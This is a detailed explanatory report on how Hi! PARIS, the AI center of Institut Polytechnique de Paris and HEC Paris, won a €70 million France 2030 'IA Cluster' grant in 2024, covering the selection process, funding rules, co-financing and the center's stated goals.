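# The selection of Hi! PARIS as a French national AI cluster in 2024

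## Hi! PARIS before 2024 and the national call it answered

On 21 May 2024, President Emmanuel Macron announced that the French state would provide €70 million over five years for Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030, an artificial intelligence (AI) project of Institut Polytechnique de Paris, the business school HEC Paris and four partners. The project was one of nine winners of a national competition for "IA Clusters" ("IA" is French for AI), large centers of AI research and training that the state funds through its France 2030 investment plan.

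Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris) and HEC Paris founded Hi! PARIS, a center for AI and data science, in September 2020. The two founders and a wider set of partners entered the competition with a larger project, Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030, which was selected in 2024.

### An engineering institute and a business school

IP Paris is a public institution that in 2020 comprised five engineering schools: École polytechnique, ENSTA Paris, ENSAE Paris, Télécom Paris and Télécom SudParis. Together they had about 8,000 students and 1,000 faculty members. HEC Paris, a management school that the Paris chamber of commerce founded in 1881, had 4,500 students and 140 permanent professors. The two institutions formalized an alliance in early 2019. They already shared a doctoral school and a master's program in data science for business when they announced the Hi! PARIS center on 15 September 2020 (IP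 Paris, *Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC Paris launch a new Center*, 2020).

The founders argued for a joint center partly to make their researchers better known. Eric Moulines of IP Paris, one of the center's two scientific directors, said the researchers already formed a significant group but were spread across several institutions, and too few students knew of them. Many very good students left for Stanford or MIT, and Moulines wanted to change how students saw French schools.

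The other argument was about what each institution would study. IP Paris would work on methods, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) and federated learning (training one model on data that stays in many places). HEC Paris would study AI in finance, marketing and organizations. They would work together on AI in health, law, regulation and the energy transition. Thierry Foucault, a finance researcher at HEC Paris and the other scientific director, said that anyone who wants to make AI meaningful has to understand both the techniques and their economic, legal and ethical consequences.

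Hi! PARIS was to work through existing schools. Its directors would run calls for research projects among the partner institutions, recruit professors and fund chairs (multi-year research grants to named professors). They also planned an engineering unit to help researchers write better code and share it. A scientific advisory board of ten academics from outside the partner institutions would give an opinion on each chair before the center granted or renewed it. The founders aimed to make the center a world leader within five years, and their goals included 30 new professors and 150 doctoral students.

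Inria, the French national research institute for digital science and technology, joined Hi! PARIS in 2021, according to the center's own profile on the recruitment site JobTeaser. Inria was also strengthening its ties with the engineering schools. In January 2021, it signed an agreement to create an Inria center at IP Paris, as announced in IP Paris' *Institut Polytechnique de Paris and Inria Strengthen their Leadership in Digital Science* (2021).

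By the time of the award, the center brought together more than 250 professors and researchers, according to HEC Paris' *The Interdisciplinary Center Hi! PARIS wins the Call for Projects Cluster AI* (2024). The launch announcement gave a higher figure of 300 researchers, but the difference does not necessarily mean the center had shrunk. The 2020 figure covered everyone at the two founding institutions who worked on AI and data science, all of whom the center could draw on from the start. The 2024 figure is for the center itself, and HEC Paris did not explain whom it counted.

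### Money from companies

At the launch the founders described Hi! PARIS as "entirely financed" by corporate patrons. The five patrons were the cosmetics maker L'Oréal, the IT consultancy Capgemini, the energy group Total (now TotalEnergies), the luxury group Kering, and Rexel, a distributor of electrical supplies. Total used much the same words a month later in *Total Sponsors a Center for Artificial Intelligence and Data in Saclay, France* (2020). By 2022 the construction group VINCI and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric had joined, bringing the number to seven, according to École polytechnique's *Centre interdisciplinaire IP Paris*. HEC Paris listed the same seven in May 2024.

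The claim that companies funded Hi! PARIS "entirely" is probably too strong. The French version of the launch announcement, IP Paris' *L'Institut Polytechnique de Paris et HEC Paris créent un Centre d'ambition mondiale* (2020), says that money for recruitment would come from both the partner companies and the academic founders. The center also started with researchers and infrastructure that the two institutions, one of them public, already had. Companies probably paid for most of what Hi! PARIS added, such as new posts and programs, while the schools kept paying for the existing researchers and infrastructure.

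The founders did not say how much the sponsors had pledged, and neither did HEC Paris in 2024. The only large figure from the launch was a goal. The founders wrote that, to achieve its ambitions, the center "should have an annual budget of 50 million euros". Nothing in the announcement indicates that the first five sponsors had promised close to that much. By comparison, the state's €70 million works out at €14 million a year.

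In return, each sponsor has a seat on a corporate advisory board, as does the chair of its own board. The members discuss strategy with the center's management, propose events, and review the annual activity and financial report. Recruitment was another motive for sponsors. Jean-Paul Agon, then chief executive of L'Oréal, said the center would help to attract and keep in Europe the talent that companies would soon need.

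### France 2030, the ANR and the 3IA institutes

While Hi! PARIS was raising money from companies, the state was already funding a different set of AI centers. France adopted a national AI strategy in 2018. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, divides the strategy into phases. The first phase, from 2018 to 2022, cost the state about €1.3 billion and mainly strengthened research. The state budgeted €1.1 billion for the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, which aimed mainly to spread AI through the economy.

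The main product of the first phase for universities was a group of four "3IA institutes" (the name stands for interdisciplinary institutes of artificial intelligence). The state had set out to back a small number of sites, typically four or five, around which the rest of French AI research would organize itself, as ANR (2018) put it in the call for candidates. An international jury recommended four, and the government confirmed them in April 2019 in French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019):

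- MIAI in Grenoble, with applications in health, the environment and energy
- 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice, with applications in health and regional development
- PRAIRIE in Paris, with applications in health, transport and the environment
- ANITI in Toulouse, with applications in transport, the environment and health

Each institute received the label for an initial four years. The state contributed €75 million across the four institutes, and public and private partners were each to contribute at least as much, for a total of at least €225 million. This averages about €14 million a year per institute, of which less than €5 million came from the national program. The founders of Hi! PARIS wanted €50 million a year, which looks very ambitious by comparison.

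Hi! PARIS was not a 3IA institute. The government had settled the list 17 months before the center existed, so the center grew without 3IA funding. In 2020 Moulines, a founder of Hi! PARIS, presented the difference as a strength, describing the 3IA institutes as technology institutes that concentrated on specific scientific issues, in contrast to the broader mix at Hi! PARIS. This description understates the scope of its four competitors, which the state had chosen for their work in fields such as health and transport as well as for their science.

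AI researchers at the founding schools did have access to state funds. In 2019, the government opened two further calls, worth about €20 million each, to teams outside the 3IA institutes. One led to 43 individual research and teaching chairs and the other to 274 doctoral contracts at 22 institutions, according to ANR's *Artificial intelligence, a priority development*. But Hi! PARIS had no multi-year state grant for the center as a whole.

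The IA Clusters offered that kind of grant, this time as part of France 2030, a €54 billion plan under the Prime Minister's authority to invest in technology from basic research to industrial production. About €3.3 billion of the plan goes to AI in all sectors, according to France 2030's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de nos quotidiens*. Four public bodies distribute the plan's money. One of them, the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), is the French research funding agency, which normally finances research project by project. For France 2030, it organizes the selection of projects in higher education and research, pays the grants and monitors how the winners use them. It had also run the 3IA competition.

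### What the state asked for in June 2023

The ANR published the call on 15 June 2023. Macron presented it at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, as part of a larger AI package, and the terms appeared the next day in the French government's *France 2030* (2023). The state would spend €500 million, later cut to €360 million, on 5 to 10 centers that an international jury would choose. The ANR at first planned seven-year projects.

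The government attached two national targets to the money. The first was to consolidate the presence of at least three French institutions among the world's top 50 universities for AI. The government did not say which ranking it meant, although universities can rank very differently from one list to the next, and "consolidate" does not make clear whether three French institutions were already in the top 50. The second target was to double the number of high-level AI specialists, mainly engineers and people with doctorates. The government gave no starting number, though it spoke of training many more of them by 2030.

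The government was more specific about training. It wanted each center to offer courses for technicians who train and deploy models, people who apply AI to other fields such as medicine, history and finance, and researchers who design a future general AI. This brief was broader than that of a research grant, and it suited Hi! PARIS, which already taught both engineers and managers.

*IA Cluster*, the ANR's later account of the competition, restates the criteria of the call. They included a critical mass in training, research and innovation, support from the national research organizations, a connection to the national computing infrastructure, and an international reputation. Candidates had to offer courses at every level of higher education, as well as continuing education and apprenticeships. The ANR also asked for a solid financial plan and for plans to attract foreign talent, work with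 start-ups, and keep the center going after the grant ended. Private money had to cover part of the cost.

The government expected bids to build on existing centers and named the 3IA institutes as the example. The ANR gave the four 3IA institutes a separate track with no preliminary round. Other applicants, including Hi! PARIS, first had to submit a letter of intent by 17 July 2023, about a month after the call came out.

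### The consortium

The resulting project had six institutional members, which IP Paris (2024) named the day after Macron's announcement. IP Paris is the coordinating institution, so it receives the grant and answers to the ANR for it. It took part with the same five schools as in 2020. HEC Paris, which had co-founded the center, led the consortium with IP Paris. Moulines heads the project.

The call required backing from national research organizations, which Hi! PARIS had from Inria and the CNRS, the national center for scientific research. Both had also helped found PRAIRIE in 2019, and News Tank's *IA Cluster* (2024) lists both as partners in the clusters that PRAIRIE's members and the University of Lorraine proposed in the same competition. Their backing therefore distinguished Hi! PARIS less than it might seem.

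The other two members, École nationale des ponts et chaussées and Université de technologie de Troyes, were teaching and research institutions that had not founded the center. The first is an engineering school with roots in civil engineering. It was a separate partner at the time of the award, but IP Paris now lists it among its own schools. The second is a public university in the Grand Est region, outside the Paris area. HEC Paris named both among the institutions whose research the project would draw on, but neither HEC Paris nor IP Paris specified a separate task for each partner when announcing the award.

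The seven sponsors do not appear on the list of members. Under ANR's *Appel à projets IA Cluster* (2023), a partner is a consortium member that helps set the project's strategy and takes part in its governance. A company could contribute money, equipment or staff time without becoming a partner, so the companies that had paid for the center's first years could keep supporting it. The new public grants were for higher education and research institutions, according to ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides des projets financés* (2023).

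## How the jury chose nine clusters out of twelve full applications

According to ANR's account of the selection, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster*, the competition had two waves. The first consisted of the four 3IA institutes, which could skip the letter of intent, and the second of all other candidates, including Hi! PARIS. An international jury received twelve full applications in the autumn of 2023, and nine won a grant.

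### Letters of intent

The ANR received 16 letters and found 14 admissible. On 26 July 2023, an "ad hoc committee" met to decide which candidates could continue. It consisted of the jury's two chairs and officials from the Prime Minister's investment office, the ministries for higher education and digital affairs, and the national AI coordination team. The committee held no hearings and assessed the letters on the quality of the consortium, the training and the funding.

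On 28 June 2023, 13 days after the call came out, IP Paris president Éric Labaye told the board that the institute would apply with HEC Paris through Hi! PARIS. He wanted the center to be one of "2 or 3" winners, according to the minutes of the meeting, Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Compte rendu de la 16ème séance du 28 juin 2023* (2023). He also thought Hi! PARIS had an advantage over its competitors because the call asked for both public and private money and the center already had corporate sponsors.

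Eight candidates from the second wave sent full applications by 9 November 2023. The ANR does not say how many of the other six in that wave the committee had rejected and how many had dropped out. It does not name the losing candidates either, but Bordeaux and Lyon were among them. Bordeaux had passed the first stage in July, according to LaBRI's *Afterwork of Creation of the Bordeaux AI-Cluster* (2023), a post by the bid's leader at the Bordeaux computer science laboratory. Lyon's own project was also unsuccessful, according to AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024), a French news agency's survey of the results.

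### The jury and its method

The jury had 16 members with expertise in AI, education or innovation. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president at the defense technology company Helsing. Seven members had their main affiliation outside France, in the United States, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Japan. The other nine worked in France, several of them at AI companies such as LightOn and Owkin.

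French AI is a small field, so many experts have ties to at least one candidate. The ANR checked the jury members' links to the projects. Members with a conflict of interest could not see that project's file and had to leave the room during the discussion. The same rules applied to the co-chairs, the ad hoc committee and the ANR's own staff.

The list of jurors shows some possible conflicts of interest. One juror was a vice-president of the University of Strasbourg, which belonged to the ENACT consortium, and another worked at Thales, which was co-financing two of the winning projects. The ANR does not say who stepped aside for which project. No juror's listed employer was a member or sponsor of Hi! PARIS, but the list gives only current positions, not past jobs or joint research.

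Each full application went through the same steps:

- The co-chairs appointed three rapporteurs, who each wrote a preliminary report independently of the other two.
- The jury discussed the three reports and sent the candidate eight written questions. Four were the same for every project and four were specific to it.
- The candidate's delegation attended a hearing of 75 minutes. It had 30 minutes to present the project and answer the written questions, followed by 45 minutes of discussion.
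- At the end of each session, the jury voted on its recommendations for all the projects it had heard. Every vote was unanimous.

The rapporteurs assessed nine fields: the consortium, training, research and innovation, European and international standing, dissemination, ambition and strategy, governance, funding, and environmental impact. The call listed many detailed criteria under these headings. For example, candidates had to show that their costs were realistic and that they would develop open and "sovereign" digital tools and bring a wider range of people into training and research.

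For each field, the rapporteurs listed strengths and weaknesses and gave a grade. An A meant the project met the criteria satisfactorily. A B meant it was convincing on most points but had serious weaknesses requiring substantial changes, and a C meant it failed overall. Each project also received an overall grade on a similar scale, where an A meant the jury should recommend it.

The ANR has not said how much weight each field carried, and its account does not include any project's grades. HEC Paris wrote in May 2024 that the jury had judged the consortium on its excellence in teaching, research, innovation and technology transfer, and on the variety of its training. These points are among the criteria, but this is the winner's own summary, and it omits governance, funding and environmental impact, which the jury also had to grade.

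### What the jury recommended

The jury could recommend a project, reject it, or postpone its decision and ask for a rescaled version at short notice. It heard the four 3IA institutes on 30 October 2023, recommended two of them and asked the other two to rescale their projects. Both submitted new versions in December, and the jury recommended them on 19 December, before it had heard any other candidate.

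The hearings for the other eight took place from 8 to 10 January 2024. The jury recommended three projects, rejected three and asked for two to be rescaled. It later accepted both rescaled projects, bringing the number of second-wave winners to five.

Hi! PARIS was one of those five, but the ANR does not say whether the jury accepted it in January or only after rescaling. A request to rescale meant that the jury was not ready to fund the project as first submitted. The ANR sent the jury's reports to the project leaders after the state had announced the results. The report on Hi! PARIS would show whether the jury asked it to rescale, but it does not appear to be public.

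### A smaller budget over fewer years

Late in the selection, the state cut the budget for the clusters from €500 million to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five. According to the Cour des comptes, the government made changes of this kind to the national AI strategy because budget constraints led it to move money around within France 2030, and because it wanted to support generative AI, which had not been a priority when it planned this phase in 2021.

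The cut led to an unplanned extra round of assessment. On 5 March 2024, the ANR began asking the nine remaining candidates for revised material, which they had to submit by 11 April. The two projects already rescaling returned to the jury on 19 April for a second hearing, this time lasting one hour. The other seven sent written additions. The full jury had assessed their seven-year plans, but the ad hoc committee of officials and the jury's co-chairs approved the five-year versions on 23 April without a hearing.

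The total fell by 28%, but the amount available per year hardly changed:

- €500 million over seven years is about €71 million a year.
- €360 million over five years is €72 million a year.

The Cour des comptes gives a different starting figure of €450 million, without explaining why. Starting from that figure, the total fell by 20% and the yearly amount rose from about €64 million to €72 million. The ANR's figure probably better reflects what candidates expected, because the government had announced €500 million in June 2023 and both IP Paris and the Bordeaux team were working with that number.

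Hi! PARIS' result follows the same pattern. In June 2023, Labaye told the Institut Polytechnique de Paris board that €100 million over seven years, or roughly €15 million a year, would allow the institute to work on a different scale in AI. The €14 million a year it received was close to what he had hoped for, although the application may have asked for a different sum. Similarly, the Grenoble institute requested almost €100 million and received €70 million, its director told AEF info.

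The cut did harm even though the yearly rate stayed steady. A doctorate in France normally takes about three years, so a five-year project can support a student from start to finish only if the student begins in the first two years. A seven-year project could have supported students who began in the first four. The Cour des comptes concluded that the cut disrupted the selection, narrowed the projects and shortened their time horizon. In 2023, it had already criticized the four-year funding of the 3IA institutes as too short-term, compared for example with similar German centers.

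### The nine awards

The French government published the amounts on 22 May 2024. The third column of the table is based on the Cour des comptes' description of what existed at each site before the competition.

| IA Cluster | Coordinating institution | Before the competition | Award (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | Université Paris Sciences et Lettres (PSL) | 3IA institute | 75 |
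| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | 3IA institute | 70 |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Center outside the 3IA program | 70 |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | Center outside the 3IA program | 35 |
| ENACT | Université de Lorraine | None listed | 30 |
| DATAIA-Cluster | Université Paris-Saclay | Center outside the 3IA program | 20 |
| ANITI IA Cluster | Université de Toulouse | 3IA institute | 20 |
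| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | 3IA institute | 20 |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | None listed | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **360** |

The three largest awards account for 60% of the money. Hi! PARIS received almost a fifth of the total, the same as Grenoble and €5 million less than PSL. Among the five winners that were not 3IA institutes, it received twice as much as the next-largest, PostGenAI@Paris.

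No public document appears to explain these differences. The government listed the amounts without comment, and neither the ANR nor the Cour des comptes gives a reason for them. Being a 3IA institute did not guarantee a large grant, since two of the four received €70 million or more and the other two received €20 million. The number of institutions does not explain the amounts either. DATAIA brought together 14 higher education and research institutions and received €20 million, whereas Hi! PARIS had ten if each of its engineering schools is counted separately.

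There is no sign in the Cour des comptes' figures that the state rewarded the projects that had attracted the most money from companies, although Labaye had seen private money as an advantage for Hi! PARIS. The Cour reports private co-financing of 220% for DATAIA and 222% for 3IA Côte d'Azur, two of the projects with the smallest grants, against 43% for Hi! PARIS. These percentages appear to compare company money with the state grant, in which case a small grant makes the percentage look larger.

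It is also unclear who set the amounts. The jury's three possible recommendations concerned whether to fund a project, and the ANR describes no step in which the jury divided up the €360 million. After the announcement, the executive director of 3IA Côte d'Azur told AEF info that the institute would have to rework its economic model to fit the funding decisions. This suggests that the state made at least some of the final funding decisions after the jury had assessed the plans. The size of Hi! PARIS's award is therefore weak evidence of how the jury ranked the cluster against the other winners.

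### Announcement and formal decision

Macron announced the winners on 21 May 2024 at a gathering of AI researchers and entrepreneurs at the Élysée Palace, timed to coincide with the VivaTech fair. The selection had ended four weeks earlier, on 23 April. The government had also used VivaTech to present the call in 2023. The Cour des comptes attributes delays in the AI strategy partly to waiting for such annual events and partly to the state's wish to assess the projects rigorously.

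Macron's announcement did not yet commit the money, because all nine awards exceeded €15 million, and France 2030 investments above that amount need approval from the plan's executive committee and then the Prime Minister. According to the Cour des comptes, this takes several months. The Prime Minister's decision came on 4 November 2024, five and a half months after the announcement and almost a year after Hi! PARIS had submitted its full application.

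During the wait, the state provided temporary funding so that the 3IA institutes could continue their work. The Cour des comptes mentions no such arrangement for the other winners, though Hi! PARIS had its corporate sponsors.

A grant's start date did not have to match the date of the decision. PSL's contract with the ANR runs for 60 months from 1 October 2024, about a month before the Prime Minister signed the decision, according to Université PSL's *Convention ANR PR[AI]RIE-PSAI* (2025).

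## What the €70 million pays for and on what conditions

The contract between IP Paris and the ANR for Hi! PARIS does not appear to be public. The ANR set out the conditions for all nine clusters in funding rules issued on 21 July 2023 and in answers to applicants' questions, last updated on 11 September 2023. Both documents predate the cut from seven years to five, and the answers are based on seven-year projects. Each cluster's contract sets its payment schedule and any special conditions, so the terms for Hi! PARIS may differ in places. The main percentages do not depend on project length, so they probably did not change.

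### Why the grant covers 100% of some costs but only half of the project

Under the ANR rules, the grant reimburses 100% of eligible costs but may cover at most 50% of the project's cost. Eligible costs are only the spending that the grant may reimburse, while the project's cost also includes what others contribute, such as the working time of professors whom the schools already employ.

For example, suppose that a small project has three costs:

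- a new doctoral student's salary, €50,000
- the time of a professor in a permanent public post, €30,000
- the time of an engineer whom a company lends to the project, €20,000

Only the student's salary is an eligible cost. The grant pays all of it, which is 50% of the €100,000 total. The professor's employer and the company cover the rest.

Co-financing covers the half that the grant does not. Companies must provide at least 20% of the total cost, a requirement that the €20,000 engineer in the example meets exactly. The rest can come from the institutions' own funds, their staff, other public bodies or companies. The ANR excludes "frais d'environnement", roughly the background costs of hosting the work, from the total when it applies the 50% limit.

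### What the grant can buy

The ANR accepts a wide range of spending as eligible:

- salaries of staff who work directly on the project, other than the normal pay of permanent public employees
- internships, and visiting professors who stay for more than six months
- student scholarships, and mobility grants for doctoral students and young researchers
- equipment, its maintenance, and the fitting out of rooms
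- computing and other shared facilities, in proportion to use
- teaching materials and extra teaching hours
- travel, patents and services from outside suppliers

The grant can also pay up to €50,000 a year for someone to take over the teaching of a professor who works on the project. It is unclear whether this limit applies to each professor or to the whole cluster. If it applies to the whole cluster, it is less than 0.4% of the €14 million a year that Hi! PARIS receives.

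The grant can also pay for general administration, but the ANR caps these overheads at 20% of the other eligible spending. Hi! PARIS could therefore spend at most about €11.7 million on overheads, which would leave €58.3 million for everything else. The center can move up to 30% of the grant, or €21 million, between equipment, staff and running costs if it informs the ANR, and needs permission only to move more.

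Some of the computing comes from outside the grant. The ANR told applicants to use regional computing centers for work those centers could handle, especially teaching, and promised the clusters access to the planned extension of Jean Zay, a national supercomputer. The state paid for that extension separately, with €40 million from the AI strategy, according to the Cour des comptes.

Companies receive none of the grant, even if they join a cluster as partners. IP Paris can share the grant with HEC Paris and the other partner institutions under written agreements. An annex to the contract sets out how much each partner gets, but the Hi! PARIS annex does not appear to be public either.

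### The budget this implies for Hi! PARIS

The center has not published a full budget for the project, but the rules imply a minimum. The figures in this table are derived from those rules and assume that Hi! PARIS spends the whole grant.

| Source of funding | Share of total cost | Over five years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| France 2030 grant | 50% (maximum) | €70 million | €14 million |
| Companies | 20% (minimum) | €28 million | €5.6 million |
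| Other co-financing | 30% | €42 million | €8.4 million |
| **Total** | **100%** | **€140 million** | **€28 million** |

Much of the "other" €42 million probably covers the salaries of researchers whom the schools, Inria and the CNRS would employ anyway, so it need not be new money. The total may be higher than €140 million. AEF info reported in May 2024 that ENACT, the cluster in Lorraine and Alsace, planned a budget of nearly €67 million for a grant of €30 million. The same ratio would give Hi! PARIS a total of about €156 million.

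The amount the companies have promised is less certain. Next to its 43% figure for Hi! PARIS, the Cour des comptes lists five of the seven 2024 sponsors, omitting Kering and Rexel. The 43% appears to be a share of the state grant, because the figures for two other clusters exceed 200%. If so, companies promised Hi! PARIS about €30 million, just above the €28 million minimum.

ENACT's numbers support this interpretation. Its private co-financing of 48% would be about €14 million, or a little over 21% of its planned budget, which also just meets the requirement. However, the interpretation does not fit every cluster. If a grant covers half of a project's cost, private co-financing must equal 40% of the grant to reach 20% of the total. PSL, Grenoble and Toulouse are below 40%, with Toulouse at 20%. Either these three fell short of the requirement or some of the percentages were calculated on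 a different basis.

The Cour concludes that company support was generally far above the 20% minimum. For Hi! PARIS, that is true only if the 43% is a share of total cost, which would mean at least €60 million from companies, but the €30 million figure seems more likely.

### Company support does not have to be cash

Whichever figure is right, companies do not have to pay all of it in money. The ANR recommends standard values for two common kinds of support in kind:

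- €200,000 for a Cifre thesis, in which a company employs a doctoral student for three years and helps to supervise the research
- €10,000 a year for each apprentice

At these values, 140 Cifre theses would reach €28 million without any donations. A more realistic mix might be 70 theses (€14 million), 200 apprentices in each of the five years (€10 million) and €4 million in cash. This mix is an illustration, as Hi! PARIS has not published its own.

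The center's existing sponsors can count toward the minimum even though they are not members of the consortium. Foreign companies also count, but foreign public bodies do not. Each company has to commit in writing for a significant period, for which the ANR gives three or four years as an example. Applicants could then assume that the support would continue at a reasonable level until the end of the project, so part of the private co-financing in each application was a forecast. The shorter projects made these forecasts less speculative, since a four-year commitment covers 80% of a five-year project but only 57% of a seven-year one.

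Counting support in kind makes sense, because a company that trains a doctoral student contributes to a center for research and training. But it makes the private share a poor measure of how much new money the grant has attracted. A company that already hired doctoral students from these schools might continue to do so under the cluster's name. The ANR asks for support that the partners obtained specifically for the project, which should rule this out, but it is hard to prove that a company would not have funded a thesis anyway.

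### Payments, checks and repayment

The ANR makes its first payment within 30 days of signing the contract and then pays once a year, until it has paid 90% of the grant, or €63 million. These payments are advances, so IP Paris does not have to spend the money first. The last €7 million depends on a favorable expert review of the project's reports and on a final statement of spending. If the partners have spent less than €70 million on eligible costs, the ANR pays only for what they spent and reclaims any excess.

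By 30 June 2025, the state had paid out €61.2 million (17%) of the €360 million for the nine clusters, according to the Cour des comptes. This is close to the 18% that one of five equal advances would represent. At the same rate, Hi! PARIS would have received about €12 million by then.

Each partner institution must submit a spending statement certified by its accounting officer or an auditor. IP Paris also sends the ANR progress reports during the project and a final report within two months of its end. The ANR can inspect sites and accounts at any time during the project and for up to two years afterward.

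The partners also have 12 months from the signing of the contract to supply a consortium agreement. It must cover who does what, how the money is divided, how the project is governed, and who owns and may publish the results. If IP Paris does not provide one, the ANR can stop the funding. A framework contract that already binds the partners can take its place if it covers the same points.

Researchers must make their peer-reviewed articles freely available as soon as they appear, under a license that lets others reuse them, and deposit the full text in HAL, the French national open archive. They have more leeway with data, which should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Any partner can also insist that results stay confidential, and the rules allow a period of secrecy when results need protection, for example before a patent application.

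If a report shows that the project is seriously behind schedule, or casts doubt on IP Paris' ability to run it, the state can suspend the grant or demand some or all of the money back. It must first give IP Paris a chance to respond. Other breaches, including refusing to allow an inspection or failing to credit France 2030 in publications, can have the same consequences. In each case the state decides, not the ANR. Full repayment seems unlikely except after serious misconduct, because much of the money would already have been spent on salaries.

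### What the co-financing rule does

The rule ties the public grant to company support. At the minimum company contribution, every €1 from companies goes with €2.50 from the state. Seven sponsors sharing the €28 million equally would each contribute €4 million over five years. If one of them left and nobody replaced it, the remaining €24 million would be enough for a project of €120 million and a grant of €60 million. If the rule were applied strictly, losing €4 million from a sponsor could cost the center another €10 million in public money.

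It is uncertain whether the state would be that strict, because the ANR rules set no specific penalty for a private share that falls below 20% after the award and provide only a general power to act on a breach. Still, Hi! PARIS has a strong reason to keep its sponsors and may have to persuade them more than once during the grant. Schneider Electric, for example, renewed its support for three years in December 2025, according to IP Paris' *Schneider Electric renews its sponsorship with Hi! PARIS* (2025).

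The state partly intends this. The jury had to consider how well each project would use public money to attract private money, and the Cour des comptes treats the level of company support as a success and a sign of real demand for the clusters. But a center that needs its sponsors may favor research that interests them or avoid research that might embarrass them. That would matter for Hi! PARIS because its subjects include the law, regulation and social effects of AI.

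The ANR's open-access requirement offers some protection by making it harder for a sponsor to keep published research to itself. The ANR also uses the consortium agreement to check that companies do not receive indirect aid, for example if a school let a company have the results of grant-funded research for less than they were worth. But this check is incomplete because only partners have to sign the agreement, and the sponsors of Hi! PARIS were not on the list of partners in 2024. Their rights and influence probably depend on separate sponsorship contracts. None of these measures directly prevents sponsors from influencing which subjects the center studies.

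The Cour des comptes criticized the clusters' funding because it goes mainly to temporary contracts and hourly-paid teaching, with no guarantee that the posts will continue. This is partly because the grant cannot pay the normal salaries of permanent public staff. The schools can use it to hire doctoral students and engineers for a few years, but must fund permanent public posts from other sources. For this reason, the Cour considers competitive grants unsuitable for creating lasting degree programs. It adds that universities struggle to match what companies pay AI specialists.

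The state had planned to address the problem with a separate €40 million program, which would have funded research chairs at the clusters on condition that the institutions created permanent posts. By mid-2025 it had committed none of this money and had postponed the program to the next phase of the AI strategy.

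## What the center promised and what had changed by 2026

HEC Paris and IP Paris published their goals for Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 on 22 May 2024, the day after Macron announced the award. Few of the goals came with numbers. HEC Paris wrote that the project would help to double the number of AI graduates, double the center's team of research engineers, and contribute to the emergence of 100 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) by 2030. In 2025 the center added two targets for student numbers. It has since reported a lot of activity but has rarely given figures from before the award for comparison.

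### Training

HEC Paris gave no starting number or deadline for the doubling and did not say whose graduates it would count. IP Paris, in its announcement, promised only to increase the number. In 2023 the government had set a target of doubling the number of high-level AI specialists in France, so HEC Paris may have meant that the center would help meet that target, not that the center's own total would double.

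In March 2025, Vincent Rapp, a former adviser to the French minister for AI, became executive director of Hi! PARIS. The center now had a much larger target, "the ambition of training 20,000 students in AI by 2030", according to IP Paris' *Vincent Rapp appointed Executive Director of Hi! PARIS* (2025). Rapp repeated the target in IP Paris' *Rapport annuel 2025* (2025). Neither text makes clear whether it means 20,000 a year or in total.

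As a yearly figure, 20,000 looks too high. IP Paris had 11,340 students in all subjects in 2025 and HEC Paris had a little over 5,000, so the center would have to teach AI to more people than its two founders enroll. But the national plans are on a similar scale. The Cour des comptes reports these yearly targets for the nine clusters together:

| Level | People trained in 2023 | Target for 2030 | Increase |
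|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 9,000 | 34,000 | 3.8 times |
| Master's | 21,000 | 45,000 | 2.1 times |
| Doctorate | 2,200 | 3,600 | 1.6 times |
| Continuing education | 7,000 | 19,000 | 2.7 times |
| **Total** | **39,200** | **101,600** | **2.6 times** |

Hi! PARIS receives about a fifth of the money, and a fifth of the 2030 total is about 20,000 people. But the center could reach that number each year only by counting many people outside its full-time degrees, such as employees on short courses. If the target is a total for the six years from 2025 to 2030, it would mean about 3,300 people a year, which seems more realistic.

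In December 2025, IP Paris said the number of students trained in AI and data science would rise from around 1,100 to nearly 2,000 "in the coming years", with help from the sponsor Schneider Electric. This target does not specify a period either. If it is yearly, it falls short of the earlier target, because even 2,000 students in each of the six years would total only 12,000. The two targets probably count different groups. The smaller may cover people who attend the center's own programs, such as its summer school, and the larger everyone who studies AI at the partner institutions.

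The center probably has more precise figures, because the ANR asked applicants for yearly training numbers and a 2022–2023 baseline. The figures for Hi! PARIS do not appear to be public.

HEC Paris' *Hi! Paris Center* gives an older goal of 500 master's students by 2025. The available figures don't show whether the center met it, because they leave out HEC Paris' master's students. IP Paris' two master's programs dedicated to AI and data take 20% of its students on two-year master's courses, which is at most about 420 people, since it has 2,110 master's-level students in total. Applications to one of the two programs, DataAI, doubled in a year, but IP Paris does not report how many more students it admitted.

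Total enrollment at IP Paris did not grow. It reported 11,400 students in its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2024) and 11,340 a year later. Any increase in AI training there up to 2025 must have come mainly from students taking more AI courses.

In February 2025, a month before the 20,000 target appeared, IP Paris president Thierry Coulhon said that the limited number of people institutions could train was one of the main obstacles in AI. He added, in the same interview for News Tank's *IA Conséquences incroyables sur l'économie, la société, l'humanité* (2025), that institutions first had to train the teachers.

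### Research

For research, the center promised a list of subjects instead of a number of results. The seven areas are:

- mathematical foundations of AI
- AI for society
- generative AI and foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes)
- trusted, frugal and interpretable AI
- AI for science and engineering
- cyber-physical systems and robotics
- AI for the economy

"Frugal" AI needs little energy and data. According to France 2030, trusted AI and frugal AI are also two of the three priorities of the national strategy, so part of the list follows the state's program. The center has not published how it divides its money among the seven areas, and public figures don't show how much of the grant goes to research on making AI reliable or on its social effects.

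In December 2025, IP Paris reported 19 research chairs, 50 collaborative projects, more than 430 publications in leading conferences and journals, and funding for 44 doctoral students and 8 postdoctoral researchers. It cited these numbers as evidence of "strong scientific momentum".

They are probably cumulative totals since 2020. A center that published a steady 86 papers a year from late 2020 would reach 430 by late 2025 without any growth after the award. Showing growth would require a similar count from around May 2024, and none appears to be public. The earliest count is of little use here. It comes from HEC Paris' page on the center, which mentions the launch of five fellowship projects, apparently in September 2021.

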